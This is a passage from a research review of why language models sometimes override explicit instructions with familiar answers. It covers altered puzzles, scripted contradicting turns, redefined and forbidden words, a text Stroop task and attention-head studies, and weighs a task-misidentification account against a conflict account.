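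"How is this possible?" is also an odd question about a man who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday. It implies that there is something to explain, which is evidence of a riddle. Some look-alikes are therefore less clear-cut than the altered chameleon puzzle, which has a sensible question and an easy answer.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Performance on altered puzzles has improved. On the 97 easy versions, GPT-4o scored 20 per cent, o1 60 per cent and o3 74 per cent. On the 64 puzzles that the researchers also moved to new settings, o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals. But some models from early 2026 still had trouble with riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually read the riddle literally when the trick was missing, and answered 91 per cent of all items correctly. Every other model treated more than a third of the look-alikes as trick questions, and Claude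 Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so these results may understate what they can do. None of these studies tested the stronger models released since.

Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent these overrides. Jang and colleagues compared models with and without a long reasoning phase on 80 altered puzzles, built from ten basic ideas, and on 84 altered mathematics problems. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B was correct 68 per cent of the time without the long phase and 37 per cent with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73 to 53 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66 per cent both ways. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle*, reasoning models did better than most other models on the easy versions, but they also differed from those models in age and training.

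The misidentification account has trouble explaining the Qwen3-32B result. An automatic judge found signs that the model had registered the altered condition in 96 per cent of its long solutions and 84 per cent of its shorter ones. So the model seemed to register the change more often when it reasoned at length, yet it answered correctly far less often. This is close to the conflict account, in which a model registers an instruction and then overrides it. However, the judge's standard was lenient, because it passed a solution if any of the first 15 paragraphs resembled a step in the correct solution.

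Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and counted the share that more closely resembled the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40 per cent, then dropped steeply. When the final answer was wrong, the reasoning increasingly resembled the original solution as it went on. On the misidentification account, this could happen because each familiar step is added to the prompt as further evidence for the familiar task. On the conflict account, each familiar step could make the next one easier to produce.

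### Missing the change or explaining it away

Given an altered puzzle, a model sometimes writes out the original solution without mentioning the change, and sometimes quotes the changed condition but treats it as a mistake. When Jang and colleagues told a model that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the model took the "not" for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. They call this second pattern "input distrust", which also covers suspected translation mistakes and other suspected errors in the question.

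A solution that doesn't mention the change is weak evidence for either account. The model may have inferred the original puzzle so confidently that one altered number made no difference. It may have represented the change internally but been unable to act on it. Or it may have failed to process the change, which would be a misreading rather than an override.

Explaining the change away, as a model did with the infertile rabbits, fits the misidentification account much better. The model treats the prompt as a miscopied version of a famous puzzle and answers the question it takes the person to have meant. That guess has some basis, because copies of well-known puzzles do contain errors and people rarely ask questions with answers as obvious as those of the edited versions. A conflict theorist has to read the model's remark about a typo as an excuse.

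If models fail on altered problems because they treat the alterations as typos, telling them that there are no typos should prevent most of the failures. Jang and colleagues tested this on the mathematics problems by adding one of three hints that the problem contained no typos and the model had to follow the instructions as given. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent, counting only the solutions that passed the judge. Its accuracy on altered problems from another collection rose from 35 per cent to between 38 and 47 per cent. Some of these gains are within the margin of error. The model may have treated the hints as mistakes too, but it seems at least as likely that treating alterations as typos causes only some of the failures.

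The mathematics scores deserve some caution in any case, because not all of the reference answers are right. One sample problem asks for every $x$ that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2,$$

and its reference solution gives both 3 and $-1$. But $-1$ makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would lose the point. The puzzles, whose answers are mostly matters of common sense, are less open to this kind of error.

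More generally, a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, because the computation that determines the answer need not follow the text. The text may leave out what mattered, or justify an answer that was already likely for other reasons. For some of the models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle*, the solutions often didn't include full reasoning. The clearest example of an answer that doesn't match the written reasoning comes from an experiment on conversations.

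### When earlier replies contradict the instruction

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) test an instruction against a growing number of examples that contradict it. A user tells the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for instance by translating it into Russian. The researchers then insert 1 to 50 scripted turns in which the assistant does something else, such as translating into French. Finally, the user asks a new question, and the model writes its own reply. For each model and instruction, the main experiment used twelve different numbers of scripted turns and 35 sets of questions.

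The rival answer in these conversations comes from the prompt itself, not from training as the Fibonacci numbers do. Training contributes a general tendency to continue patterns. If this is an override, it is one in a looser sense than the altered puzzles are. It is still a good case for misidentification, because models infer tasks from demonstrations.

The study tested 13 models on 13 instructions. Five required a fixed phrase whatever the question, such as "USA" when the scripted replies said "EU", and eight required a real task, such as translating, writing code in a particular language or adopting a persona. Three of the models also received three control instructions. Average compliance ranged from 1 per cent (Qwen3-235B) to 99 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) on the fixed phrases, and from 4 per cent (Hermes-4 70B) to 70 per cent (Llama 3.3) on the tasks. With the fixed phrases, four models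 complied no more than half the time after a single scripted turn, while Llama 3.3 still complied 95 per cent of the time after 50 turns.

General ability predicted little about compliance. Compliance with the fixed phrases did not correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, or on IFBench, a test of instruction following. For the tasks, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55 and just missed significance. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Training had a clearer effect. In OLMo 3.1 32B, preference training raised compliance on the tasks from 4 to 22 per cent, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not raise it further. Davidson and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with instruction vectors in OLMo-2.

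Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked for. Models followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32 per cent of the time, but "I hate being helpful" only 18 per cent of the time. For "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. Most of the difference came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87 per cent of the time when the instructed phrase was true or agreed with its training, and 6 per cent when it was false or went against its training. When the instructed phrase was false or went against training, the scripted replies contained the phrase that training favours, so the examples and the trained habit both favoured disobeying the instruction. A Bayesian would attribute the lower compliance to the low prior probability of an assistant who hates being helpful, while a conflict theorist would say that the instruction competed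 with both the examples and the habit.

Each extra turn adds evidence but also puts more text between the instruction and the final question, so the number of turns does not measure evidence alone. Separating the two effects would require conversations of the same length in which the earlier replies neither follow nor break the instruction.

### Copying a phrase or inferring a task

On average, models resisted the scripted replies better when the instruction was a task (43 per cent compliance) than a fixed phrase (27 per cent). Unlike a fixed phrase, a task requires the model to read the question, and its replies vary. Camassa and Shiller used the three control instructions to separate these two differences, testing Gemma-3 27B, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. One instruction was to classify the question as science or humanities in a single word. The other two were to write a few sentences about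 a random animal or a random geographical topic, whatever the question was.

| Instruction | Must read the question | Replies vary | Gemma-3 27B (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always say "USA" | No | No | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| Classify the question | Yes | No | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Random animal facts | No | Yes | 40 | 94 | 73 |
| Random geography facts | No | Yes | 42 | 79 | 51 |
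| Average of the eight tasks | Yes | Yes | 38 | 57 | 70 |

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of resistance. This holds for Gemma and GPT-5.2, but Llama 3.3 did better with one-word replies than with varied output, a difference that the average across the three models doesn't show.

For most of the models, the result is hard to explain with a simple version of the misidentification account. A French reply is about as unexpected under an instruction to translate into Russian as "EU" is under an instruction to say "USA", so each scripted reply should be similarly strong evidence against the instructed task, whether or not the replies vary. Camassa and Shiller suggest a different mechanism for fixed phrases, in which attention heads that copy repeated text overwhelm the model's representation of the task. If they are right, a model that says "EU" after a few turns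 may not have inferred any task. Copying would have overridden the instruction, which is a form of conflict. The varied tasks would then be better evidence for misidentification, since copying alone doesn't produce a French translation of a new question. However, Camassa and Shiller measured only behaviour, so the role of copying heads here remains a conjecture.

### What the models wrote about the contradiction

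A long reasoning phase raised compliance in this experiment. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2 to 68 per cent on fixed phrases and from 4 to 60 per cent on tasks. GPT-5.2 rose from 17 to 64 per cent on fixed phrases and from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks. Camassa and Shiller publish three examples of Hermes's reasoning in which it still followed the scripted replies, and these examples suggest different explanations.

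In one case, the user had asked for Russian translations and the assistant had given 43 French ones. The model quotes the instruction several times, notes the contradiction, decides that the user probably meant to write "French", and answers in French. It again explains the contradiction as a typo, this time using the 43 earlier replies as evidence.

In another, the instructed phrase was "I hate being helpful" and the scripted replies said "I love being helpful". The model wrongly concludes from these replies that the assistant "is programmed to respond positively" and can't comply, and then repeats the positive phrase. The model understands the request but is wrong about the character it is playing, which is also a kind of misidentification.

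Only the remaining example fits the conflict account. The instruction was to say "USA", but the earlier replies were "EU". The model calls those replies a mistake, decides to correct it, ends its reasoning with "So the response should be 'USA'", and outputs "EU". It had identified the instructed task and explicitly chosen it. Misidentification could still explain the result, because Li and colleagues found that the state that makes a model perform a task often forms only just before the answer. When the reply began, the model might have formed a new state from a conversation in which every visible reply was "EU". That is possible, but it means that a model can identify the right task in words and lose it one token later. Camassa and Shiller don't report how often each of the three patterns occurred.

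They also asked all 13 models, just before the final question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the scripted replies. The predictions were correct 83.5 per cent of the time, but this figure overstates how well the models can predict their own behaviour, because most of them usually followed the replies and predicted that they would. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14 per cent of cases but followed it in 93 per cent. Asking for a prediction also changed compliance, lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41 to 14 per cent and raising GPT-5.2's from 10 to 33 per cent. So a model's prediction of which task it will perform is poor evidence of the task it has adopted, at least for fixed phrases, the only instructions tested this way.

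### One sentence that changes how an instruction works

A single sentence can sometimes make a model override an instruction, as many scripted turns can. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, inserted one sentence that used one of the two words, and then asked the model to complete a new sentence. They tested 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. Without the inserted sentence, the model followed the instruction. When told to read "letter" as "mouse", for example, it tended to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18 to 2 per cent.

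The effect of the inserted sentence depended on how it related to the instruction:

| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Sentence to complete | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray … | Almost none; "letter" stays ahead |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the … | "Letter" overtakes "mouse" |
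| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray … | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the … | "Mouse" becomes less likely but stays ahead |

Without an instruction, the same sentences had little effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the redefinition as evidence about how the words are being used and revises it when later usage differs. On this view, the inserted sentence changes what the model takes the instruction to mean rather than competing with it, which fits the misidentification account.

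They acknowledge that they cannot rule out priming, the tendency of a word to become more likely once it has appeared. In the first three rows of the table, the word in the inserted sentence ends up ahead, as priming would predict. Only the last row goes against it, because "mouse" becomes less likely even though it has just appeared. That result is fragile, since the probability of the repeated word rose slightly in a smaller test with 56 pairs and an instruction that applied "for the rest of this conversation". The two reversals remained in that test, but priming can explain them.

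The instruction also covers only how to interpret a word, while the test measures which word the model writes. Someone told to read "letter" as "mouse" could still write "mouse" when they mean a mouse, as the prompt does in "The mouse eats crumbs". A model that completes the cat sentence with "mouse" has therefore arguably understood the instruction better than one that writes "letter".

### Whether following the examples is an error

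The same doubt applies to the scripted conversations. A user who asks for Russian, receives 43 French translations and keeps asking questions without complaint may well be content with French. If instructions are only evidence about what the user wants, a French reply could be the best guess, and the model would not have misidentified the task. Calling the reply an error assumes that an explicit instruction takes priority over examples and stays in force until the user withdraws it. Developers may have good reasons to train models to treat instructions that way, but that is a decision about how assistants should behave, and it can't be settled from the prompt.

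This defence is weaker for the altered puzzles. A suspected misprint is a reason to mention the possibility, and an unsure model can answer the question as written and then add the solution to the original puzzle. Solving the original puzzle instead, without telling the user, serves them badly even when the suspicion is reasonable.

Camassa and Shiller came close to removing the ambiguity. In a further control, they told six models in advance that they would script the assistant's replies, that the scripting would stop at some point, and that the model should always follow the instruction. With "USA" as the instructed answer, five of the six complied more often. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14 to 54 per cent and Gemma-3 27B from 8 to 35, so these models had probably been treating the scripted replies as evidence of what to do. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7 to 11 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B fell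 from 100 to 52, which Camassa and Shiller attribute to the small sample, although a fall that large is hard to attribute to chance. When a model has been told why the earlier replies are "EU" and still answers "EU", ambiguity no longer explains the answer. The misidentification account can explain such cases only if the model is bad at using what it has been told, whereas the conflict account can explain them by a strong tendency to copy.

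## Overrides that look like conflict: redefined and forbidden words

Unlike an altered puzzle, a prompt that redefines or forbids a single word usually has no famous original to suggest a different task. In many such cases, the instruction clearly shifts the model's probabilities in the intended direction, but the familiar answer keeps some probability and is sometimes still the one the model gives. These cases are the hardest for the misidentification account to explain, because the instruction and the habit both seem to affect the output.

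### The pull of a word's usual meaning

Suppose a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the prompt then asks for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest" and the familiar answer is "hospital". To measure how much the usual meaning interferes, Wang compared this prompt with a neutral control, which defines a word with weak associations, such as "class", as "forest" and asks for a word related to "class". The two candidate answers are the same in both prompts, so any difference must come from the defined word. ("Forest" is a slightly odd answer, since "tree" would be a better word related to "forest", but the control has the same flaw.)

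The score of a prompt $x$ compares the instructed answer $t$ with the familiar answer $d$:

$$S(x)=\log P(t\mid x)-\log P(d\mid x).$$

Interference is the average score over several neutral controls minus the score of the conflict prompt:

$$\Delta=\overline{S(x_{\text{neutral}})}-S(x_{\text{conflict}}).$$

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the control with "class" scored 16.78 and the prompt with "doctor" scored 8.03, a loss of 8.75. The average loss over six neutral words was 8.61. The scores are natural logarithms, so "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the control and still about 3,000 times as probable in the conflict prompt. The model did not override the definition, and checking only which answer was more probable would have missed the interference.

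This example is unusually strong. Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, counting pretrained and instruction-tuned versions separately. Average interference per model ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, enough to divide the instructed answer's advantage by roughly 4 to 15. In about a fifth of individual comparisons, the familiar word did not reduce the advantage. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed somewhat less interference after Wang controlled for other differences.

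Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred "hospital" to "forest" when asked for a word related to "doctor" without any redefinition. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, a stronger preference was associated with more interference.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference | Extra interference per unit of prior preference |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opposites | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 0.03 (not reliably above zero) |
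| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 3.97 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous words and names | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical terms | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 0.19 |

The prompts about opposites asked for a synonym, while the others asked for a related word, so the exception may be due to what the prompts asked for rather than the kind of redefinition.

The conflict account explains the growth directly, since a stronger habit should take more support from the instructed answer. If the two tendencies combine as weighted log-probabilities, as in the "Tiger" example, the last column would give the weight of the habit. But averaging over tasks can produce interference too. If the model gives a small probability to "doctor" having its usual meaning, "hospital" receives some of that probability. In the Gemma example, a posterior of about 1 in 3,000 for the usual meaning would be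 enough to produce the interference, if that meaning made "hospital" about as likely as the new meaning made the instructed answer. It would be strange, though, to say that a model with so little doubt had misidentified the task.

### Restoring the instructed answer

Wang then used activation patching to find out which internal states could undo the interference. The experiment copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the defined word where it recurs in the question. If $M$ is the instructed answer's logit minus the familiar answer's logit, recovery is

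$$R=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}}-M_{\text{conflict}}},$$

so a value of 1 means that the patch restored the whole margin. Patching all three positions gave an average recovery between 0.92 and 1.06 in each of five models. At the same layers, the best pair of positions gave between 0.59 and 0.89.

Both prompts contain the same word at the position of the new meaning, but the model encoded that word differently depending on which word it defined. Part of the damage may therefore occur while the model reads the definition, well before it chooses an answer. This fits the misidentification account better than a contest confined to the last layers would.

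In a further test, Wang kept the other two patches and took the activation for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases and was negative on average in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, the logits changed as follows:

| Activation at the new meaning | Instructed answer | Familiar answer | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| From a different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

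The mismatched patch weakened the familiar answer more than the matched patch did, but it weakened the instructed answer even more, so the margin still got worse. Weakening the familiar answer therefore restores the margin only if the instructed answer stays strong.

This is a problem for any version of the conflict account in which removing the rival is always enough. It is weaker evidence about what originally went wrong, because an activation from another item usually belongs to a different new meaning. The patch could have made the model lose track of "big" just by supplying information about another word. Wang suggests repeating the test with donor items that share the same target.

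The patching also covered only opposites that had shown interference, in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Since prior preference did not predict interference for opposites, the patching can't explain why prior preference did predict it for the other three kinds.

### Forbidden words in one model

In these tests, the familiar answer often ranks first when it is forbidden, but rarely when a word is redefined. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as what a hammer drives in, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the prohibition was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when that probability was at least 0.8. The logistic curve that Rana fitted to this rise is compatible with both accounts, and it describes groups of prompts much better than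 individual prompts.

For the internal analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model used the forbidden word when it always took its most probable token. Of the prompts with a baseline of at least 0.8, 438 failed and 465 succeeded. Without the prohibition, the two groups looked almost the same. With it, the word's probability fell by an average of 0.90 in the successes and 0.19 in the failures. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word is unlikely to appear once its probability has fallen that far. Still, where the prohibition worked, it removed nearly all of the word's probability. It looks as if the model either adopts the restriction or disregards it, although softmax also pushes probabilities towards the extremes when logits differ by several points.

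Rana converted the residual stream into word probabilities after each of the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, to see where the failures and successes diverge. The forbidden word had almost no probability before layer 22. After that, with the prohibition in place, its probability kept rising in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell.

On prompts with a high baseline, the last layer's feed-forward part added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Its attention part subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the prohibition, both parts contributed nearly the same amounts in the two groups, so the gap depends on how the model processed the instruction.

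Most of the gap comes from how strongly the feed-forward part pushes towards the word, and only a little from how strongly attention pushes against it. This does not quite fit the idea of a fixed habit meeting a separate opposing force. The instruction seems to have influenced even the push towards the word, as it might if earlier layers had already determined which task to perform. A conflict theorist can reply that the competition took place in those earlier layers and that the last layer reflects its result.

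Rana also patched the residual stream at the point where the answer begins, replacing it with the stream from the run without the prohibition. Up to layer 17 this changed almost nothing, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. In successes, patching later layers undid the suppression, raising the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26. The larger rise of 0.38 at layer 27 is uninformative, because replacing the stream after the last layer simply reproduces the output without the prohibition. In failures, patching later layers lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had made the word more likely on average in those prompts. However, this sample took equal numbers of prompts from each range of baseline probability, so it overrepresents failures with a low baseline, in which prohibitions typically backfire.

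The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but also in 93 per cent of successes. This pattern therefore can't be what makes a prompt fail, even though it could plausibly make the prohibition work as a mention of the word. Rana's first version lacked the comparison with successes. For the current version, Rana corrected several errors and reran all the experiments.

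### Three groups of failures

The prohibition's effect on the forbidden word's probability is a better guide. Rana sorted the 624 failures by this measure, which also divides the 1,876 successes.

| Effect of the prohibition on the word's probability | Failures (%) | Successes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9 | 33.1 |
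| Raised it | 27.2 | 12.8 |

The middle row looks the same for failures and successes, but the causes are probably different. In many successes the word was unlikely from the start, so its probability couldn't fall much. In failures it was likely and stayed likely.

When the prohibition clearly lowered the word's probability and the model still produced it, the conflict account gives the more natural explanation, that the instruction acted in the right direction but too weakly. The misidentification account can describe the same result as averaging between an ordinary question and a question with a restriction. A model that gave the restricted question all the weight would assign the forbidden word a probability near zero, so the fraction of the word's original probability that remains would be the posterior probability of the ordinary question. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60, for instance, would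 put that posterior at about 63 per cent. But the model would then have given the instructed task more than a third of the weight, and anyone who accepts this is close to conceding that the model had registered the instruction.

The failures in which the probability barely moved favour misidentification, if they favour either account. These outputs show little sign of the internal state that the conflict account requires. The model may have treated the prompt as an ordinary question, or it may not have processed the prohibition properly, which would be a misreading rather than an override.

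Probabilities can also understate a prohibition's effect. A fall from 0.999 to 0.95 is only about 0.05, but it requires a large drop in the word's logit, about four points relative to the alternatives. A case like that belongs with the partly successful prohibitions. Since Rana sorted the failures by probability, the middle group may well contain both kinds.

Neither account, as it stands, explains the cases where the prohibition raised the word's probability, because the instruction strengthened the familiar answer instead of failing to suppress it. A conflict theorist can again appeal to the idea that naming a word makes it easier to produce, which would explain why the effect is twice as common in failures as in successes.

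In the 62 failures where the baseline was below 0.2, the prohibition may have told the model which word was expected. It raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. The model had no strong tendency to say these words otherwise, so they were hardly familiar answers. Some of the questions were deliberately strange, including one about a dungeon compiler that prints a sentence with a missing word. A reader could easily be unsure of that word until the prohibition named it. People mostly forbid a word when it is the expected answer, so a prohibition is a good clue. A model that uses the clue to fill in the blank has misidentified the task, because it is trying to give the expected word when it should avoid it. But a model that merely copies a word from the prompt would show the same rise, and Rana's measurements cannot distinguish the two.

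### Reading the word instead of naming the colour

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. It is psychologists' best-known example of a habit that interferes with an instruction. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models a text version in which a label replaced the ink, and the models had to name the colour on the label and ignore the word. They compared the results with published data from people who had done the task with real colours.

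| | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct when word and colour agree | 92.6 | 97.6 |
| Correct when they differ | 55.5 | 92.5 |
| Answered with the word when they differ | 37.6 | 4.2 |

In about 85 per cent of their errors on the conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself. At first sight, this is the clearest case of a habit overriding an instruction.

The human effect is usually explained by people having far more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours. But this explanation does not easily apply to a language model, which receives both the word and the label as text, so it is less obvious why one should be more habitual. Most of the errors would also be correct answers if the task were to read the word. When the word and the colour agree, both tasks have the same answer, so, as Hou and colleagues point out, a model can do well on those items without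 having understood the instruction. Misidentification explains the pattern at least as well as conflict does, even though the experiment comes from research on conflict.

The gap between models and people was much smaller for larger models. Across all 54 models, errors on conflicting items rose by 32 percentage points more than they did for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was 4 points, with a margin of error that included zero, and only three had a larger rise than people. Size may not be the cause, because an analysis across all the models found no reliable decline in interference with size. The models also had no time limit and gave one answer per item, so the test could detect interference only when it changed the answer.

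### Remembered facts and copied statements

If two tendencies compete inside a model, researchers might be able to find the components responsible for each. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tried this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The redefinition calls for "Google", and the remembered fact is "Apple". GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters, copied the answer from the prompt about 96 per cent of the time. Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered fact in 30 per cent of cases.

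A few attention heads in the later layers of GPT-2 strongly favoured the copied word, and two others favoured the fact. When the researchers multiplied those two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia, a similar change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent. Separate heads seemed to carry the fact and the copied statement, which would be good evidence for conflict.

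Ortu and colleagues found, however, that the heads that favour the fact also attend to "Google" and mainly lower its logit, which leaves "Apple" ahead with little direct increase in its own logit. These heads therefore do not seem to recall the fact. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the heads suppress false statements or copying in general. They changed the prompt to state first that Apple developed the iPhone, which is true. Strengthening the heads made correct answers less common, and with ten times the usual attention, both models gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time. The heads apparently suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

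Campregher and colleagues also analysed separately the prompts in which the subject's name contains the answer. With the strengthened heads, GPT-2 gave the fact in 71 per cent of those prompts but only 23 per cent of the others. Many of the facts it seemed to recall may therefore have come from the prompt. In Pythia, some heads favoured the copied word for one kind of answer and the fact for another, so they did not consistently favour either copying or recall.

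In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia but found much less specialisation among attention heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Changing that model's most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Either more heads are involved in this model, or the method fails to find the relevant ones.

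The changes that Dotsinski and colleagues made to the prompt are more relevant to overrides. GPT-2 gave the factual answer about 5 per cent of the time after "Redefine" and 3 per cent after "Fact Check", although the second phrase normally invites a correction. When they kept "Redefine" but replaced the repeated sentence with a question about which company developed the iPhone, the figure rose to about 50 per cent, on a somewhat different set of prompts. Apparently GPT-2 was continuing the repeated sentence, and the instruction to redefine had little effect. The experiments show that copying and its suppression can oppose each other inside a model, but they are weak evidence that an instruction and a habit oppose each other.

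### Definitions as uncertain evidence

A defender of the misidentification account can reply that a model treats a definition as evidence about what a word means in the text. Writers sometimes forget their own definitions or later use a word in its ordinary sense. A model that has learned this would assign some probability to "hospital" even without a competing habit.

Wang discusses a related idea from Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in which a reasoner with limited computation gives new evidence less than its full weight but keeps the prior at full weight. For two possible meanings, $A$ (the new one) and $B$ (the usual one), the rule would be

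$$\log\frac{p(A\mid\text{prompt})}{p(B\mid\text{prompt})}=\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}+\beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid A)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid B)},$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 for the usual meaning and the definition is 1,000 times likelier if the new meaning applies. An exact Bayesian gives the new meaning a probability of 0.98. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the evidence counts for only 2.76 instead of 6.91, and the probability falls to 0.44. A model like this could override a very clear definition.

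Wang objects that a definition is not this kind of evidence, because it sets what a word means within a certain scope and leaves the reader nothing to doubt. A rule that suits uncertain evidence will therefore leave interference where there should be none. This is a good argument about how a model ought to treat definitions, but a model might still treat them as uncertain. Wang's experiments do not estimate $\beta$ or show that models follow such a rule.

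Some models do reject definitions openly. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave three commercial models 30 short questions about logic and circuits. One question redefined a NAND gate to output 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected this definition and used the standard one. It had registered the new definition and apparently treated it as a mistake, much as other models did with altered puzzles.

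Another question defined $AB$ as $A+B$, where the plus sign means "or", and asked for a simpler form of $AB+A'B$, where $A'$ means "not $A$". Under this definition, the expression becomes $A+B+A'+B$, which is always 1. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered $B$, which is correct only under the ordinary rules. Thota and colleagues classify this as a return to the familiar meaning, but it could be either a misidentified task or a habit that overrode the definition. The models scored 86, 86 and 71 per cent on questions of this kind. These scores differ by only about one question, and there were too few questions to estimate reliably how often such failures occur.

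One difficulty for the reply is that Wang still found interference when the prompt made the definition's scope explicit. Prompts with the phrase "Using only this glossary" leave little doubt about which meaning applies, but they showed an average interference of 2.06.

The other difficulty is the size of the effect. If the prior is over the two answers and keeps its full weight, a one-unit stronger preference for "hospital" should reduce support for "forest" by about one unit. Wang found a reduction of only 0.15 to 0.20 units for the three kinds of redefinition in which the preference mattered. A defender can reply that the relevant prior is over the two meanings of "doctor" instead. Interference should then depend on how probable "hospital" is under the usual meaning, and hardly at all on how improbable "forest" is. Wang's measure of prior preference combines the two probabilities, so the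 published slopes don't show whether this is right.

### How far the idea of a task can stretch

The reply counts "answer with the usual meaning of 'doctor'" as a latent task. That is reasonable, because the usual meaning would settle many other questions as well, such as where a doctor works. But if any uncertainty at all can count as uncertainty about tasks, the account stops explaining anything. One could invent a separate task for every possible answer, such as "say 'hospital'" and "say 'forest'", and give each task $k$ the probability of its answer:

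$$P(y)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[y=k],\qquad w_k=P(k).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 when $y$ is the answer that task $k$ requires, and 0 otherwise. This equation is true of every model, including one in which two habits compete, because it only renames the probabilities of the answers.

To avoid this, a latent task must cover more than the question at hand, and there must be a reason to propose it besides the error it is meant to explain. Reading the word in the Stroop task meets both conditions, because it is a familiar task and it predicts which wrong answer the model will give on each item. Treating a prompt that forbids a word as an ordinary question also meets them, and it fits the failures in which the prohibition hardly changed anything.

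The usual meaning of a redefined word also qualifies, but it explains less than the misidentified-task account needs. In the "doctor" example, the model could have been almost certain of the new meaning and still have shown all the interference that Wang measured. Its answer would have been right for the instructed task. Uncertainty about the task may explain the probability left on "hospital", but the model has not misidentified the task.

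Partly successful prohibitions are harder still for the misidentified-task account to explain. The two tasks are easy to name, but there is no evidence apart from the failure itself for giving the ordinary question 63 per cent of the weight and the restricted one 37. A defender who accepts that split agrees with the conflict account that two candidate behaviours were active together and that the stronger one determined the answer. To disagree, the defender would have to show that the model had selected the ordinary question before it answered.

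## Experiments that could separate the two accounts

Researchers can test whether a model had settled on the familiar task before it answered by reading its activations during an override, altering those activations, or changing the prompt in ways that should have different effects under the two accounts. Five such experiments are practical on models with open weights. Researchers have already run a close version of each, but mostly on cases that are not quite overrides.

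### Reading the task during an override

The most direct experiment is to test which task the model represents just before it gives the familiar answer. A researcher trains a probe to recognise both the instructed task and the familiar one, using prompts where the model follows instructions, and then applies the probe to prompts where the model overrides them. On the misidentification account, the probe should detect the familiar task and little or nothing of the instructed one, while on the conflict account it should detect both.

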